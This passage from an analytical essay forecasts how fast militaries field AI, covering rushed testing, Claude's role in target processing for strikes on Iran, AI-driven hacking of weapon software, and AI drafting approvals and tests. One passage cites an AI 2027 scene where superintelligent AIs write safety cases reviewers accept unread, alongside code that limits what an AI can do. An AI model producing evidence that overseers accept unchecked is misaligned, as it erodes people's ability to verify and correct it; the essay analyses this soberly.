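Fielding a system before its tests are complete works less well when the system is expensive or crewed. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before its tests were complete, and engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did. A state that skips the tests of a large aircraft may get it first and then have to ground it. The advantage therefore probably goes to states that can fail without heavy losses and learn quickly, not simply to those willing to take any risk.

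Some of that advantage also passes to cautious states, because a country with strict rules at home can buy a product that someone else has tested. Sullivan describes a Ukrainian programme, Test in Ukraine, that lets foreign companies try their weapons in combat. The companies get results within days, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the danger.

### Decision support and cyber operations

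In the worked forecast, the January model reaches decision support about three years before a model of similar ability reaches a drone. If frontier AI changes the military balance in the next few years, it will most likely do so through planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

Arriving first does not guarantee much effect. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. But by Steckler's count, American strikes on Iran averaged about 340 a day in the first 38 days, well below the 1,000 targets a day the military could process without Claude. Claude may have mattered more on the busiest days or improved the choice of targets, but over the whole campaign something else, perhaps aircraft, munitions or human approval, seems to have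 limited the number of strikes. Steckler judges that the faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

Cyber operations depend less on hardware and approvals. An attacker can run a model in a data centre and needs no aircraft or explosives, although a commander still has to authorise the attack. In *AI 2027*, hacking is the first AI ability that officials regard as a critical military advantage. They reach this view in February 2027, when the model is slightly worse than the best human hackers but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. That part of the scenario is plausible because it requires few of the approvals in this procedure.

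Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and on an office network they can often fix them within days. Weapons are harder to protect because repairs have to be certified. If a new model finds a flaw in an aircraft's flight software, an attacker can try to exploit it immediately, before the repair is approved. Slow approvals could therefore make old weapons more vulnerable as hacking models improve, and armed forces may need a faster approval process for security repairs than for new features.

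### Using AI to shorten the approvals

AI could shorten some of the approvals themselves, but the 2026 evidence for this so far is mostly about paperwork. The Pentagon is testing agents that write security documents, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* suggests using AI to draft contracts. There seems to be no public case yet of an authority certifying an aircraft or weapon based on tests, safety evidence or proofs that an AI wrote.

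The time AI could save depends on how much of an approval is spent writing documents. If documents take up 40 per cent of a 24-month approval, and AI produces them in a tenth of the time, the total falls to about 15 months. Even if AI wrote them instantly, the approval would take more than 14 months, because the rest of the time goes on flight tests, meetings and waiting for an official to become available.

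Writing tests is a promising use for a model, because it can produce thousands of them overnight. But if the same model also wrote the software, the same misreading of a requirement may appear in both the code and the tests, and the software will pass despite the error. Using a different model, or having people write the tests for the most dangerous functions, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

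Mathematical proofs avoid part of this problem because a small, trusted program can check every step, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the requirements are right. Boeing's requirements for the 737 MAX, for example, were wrong.

The simple code that limits what an AI can do may be the best place to start, because it is conventional and fairly short and therefore suits proof much better than a neural network does. If engineers could prove that a drone's flight software stays safe whatever messages the mission software sends, they would have strong grounds for replacing the mission software without recertifying the aircraft.

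Safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough, are harder to automate. In *AI 2027*, a sceptic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, which are not proofs. A colleague replies that they look convincing and nothing bad has happened. Reviewers could soon face a milder version of this problem. If AI produces ten times as much evidence, the same few officials have to read it, and Steckler argues that human evaluators already limit how fast the military can validate autonomous systems. Officials could shorten the delay by signing without reading, but their approval would then be weak evidence that a system is safe.

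In a forecast, any time saved is best applied to particular steps. If AI halved all three durations for fitting the small model to the drone, the median in the worked example would fall from 42 months to 36.

### Common errors

A named unit that has used the system in an operation is much better evidence of fielding than an announcement or a delivery to a warehouse, though forecasters often count either as fielding. Official praise is also poor evidence of use. In 2024 the Army was still publishing papers on the benefits of pairing Apaches with Shadows, months after it had announced the end of the programme.

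Another mistake is to apply one average to every system. The twelve-year figure would have overestimated the delay for LUCAS by more than a decade, and a forecast based on LUCAS would underestimate the delay for a nuclear submarine by just as much.

It is also a mistake to count network access to a frontier model as a weapon deployment. Most of the three million people to whom the Pentagon has promised frontier models will use them for writing and searching. But ignoring decision support because it doesn't fire anything would be a mistake too, since it contributed to strikes in Iran.

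Finally, many forecasts assume that peacetime rules would hold in a war. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall first in a total war with a country such as China. After Pearl Harbor, the United States set up a board with sweeping power over industry within weeks. Smaller wars weaken these obstacles much less. In Iraq, troops waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, despite urgent requests. Industrial limits would persist even in a total war, because the United States depends on China for drone batteries, rare earths and many simple chips, and developing other suppliers takes years.

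A forecaster can handle this by estimating the delay separately for peace and war and weighting each estimate by the probability of that condition. If a war abolished the combat drone's safety, legal and autonomy reviews and cut testing to 2, 4 or 12 months, the median delay would fall from 42 months to 30. Most of those 30 months would be spent waiting for a small enough model and fitting it to the drone. Extra money and engineers might shorten that time, but waiving the rules would not.
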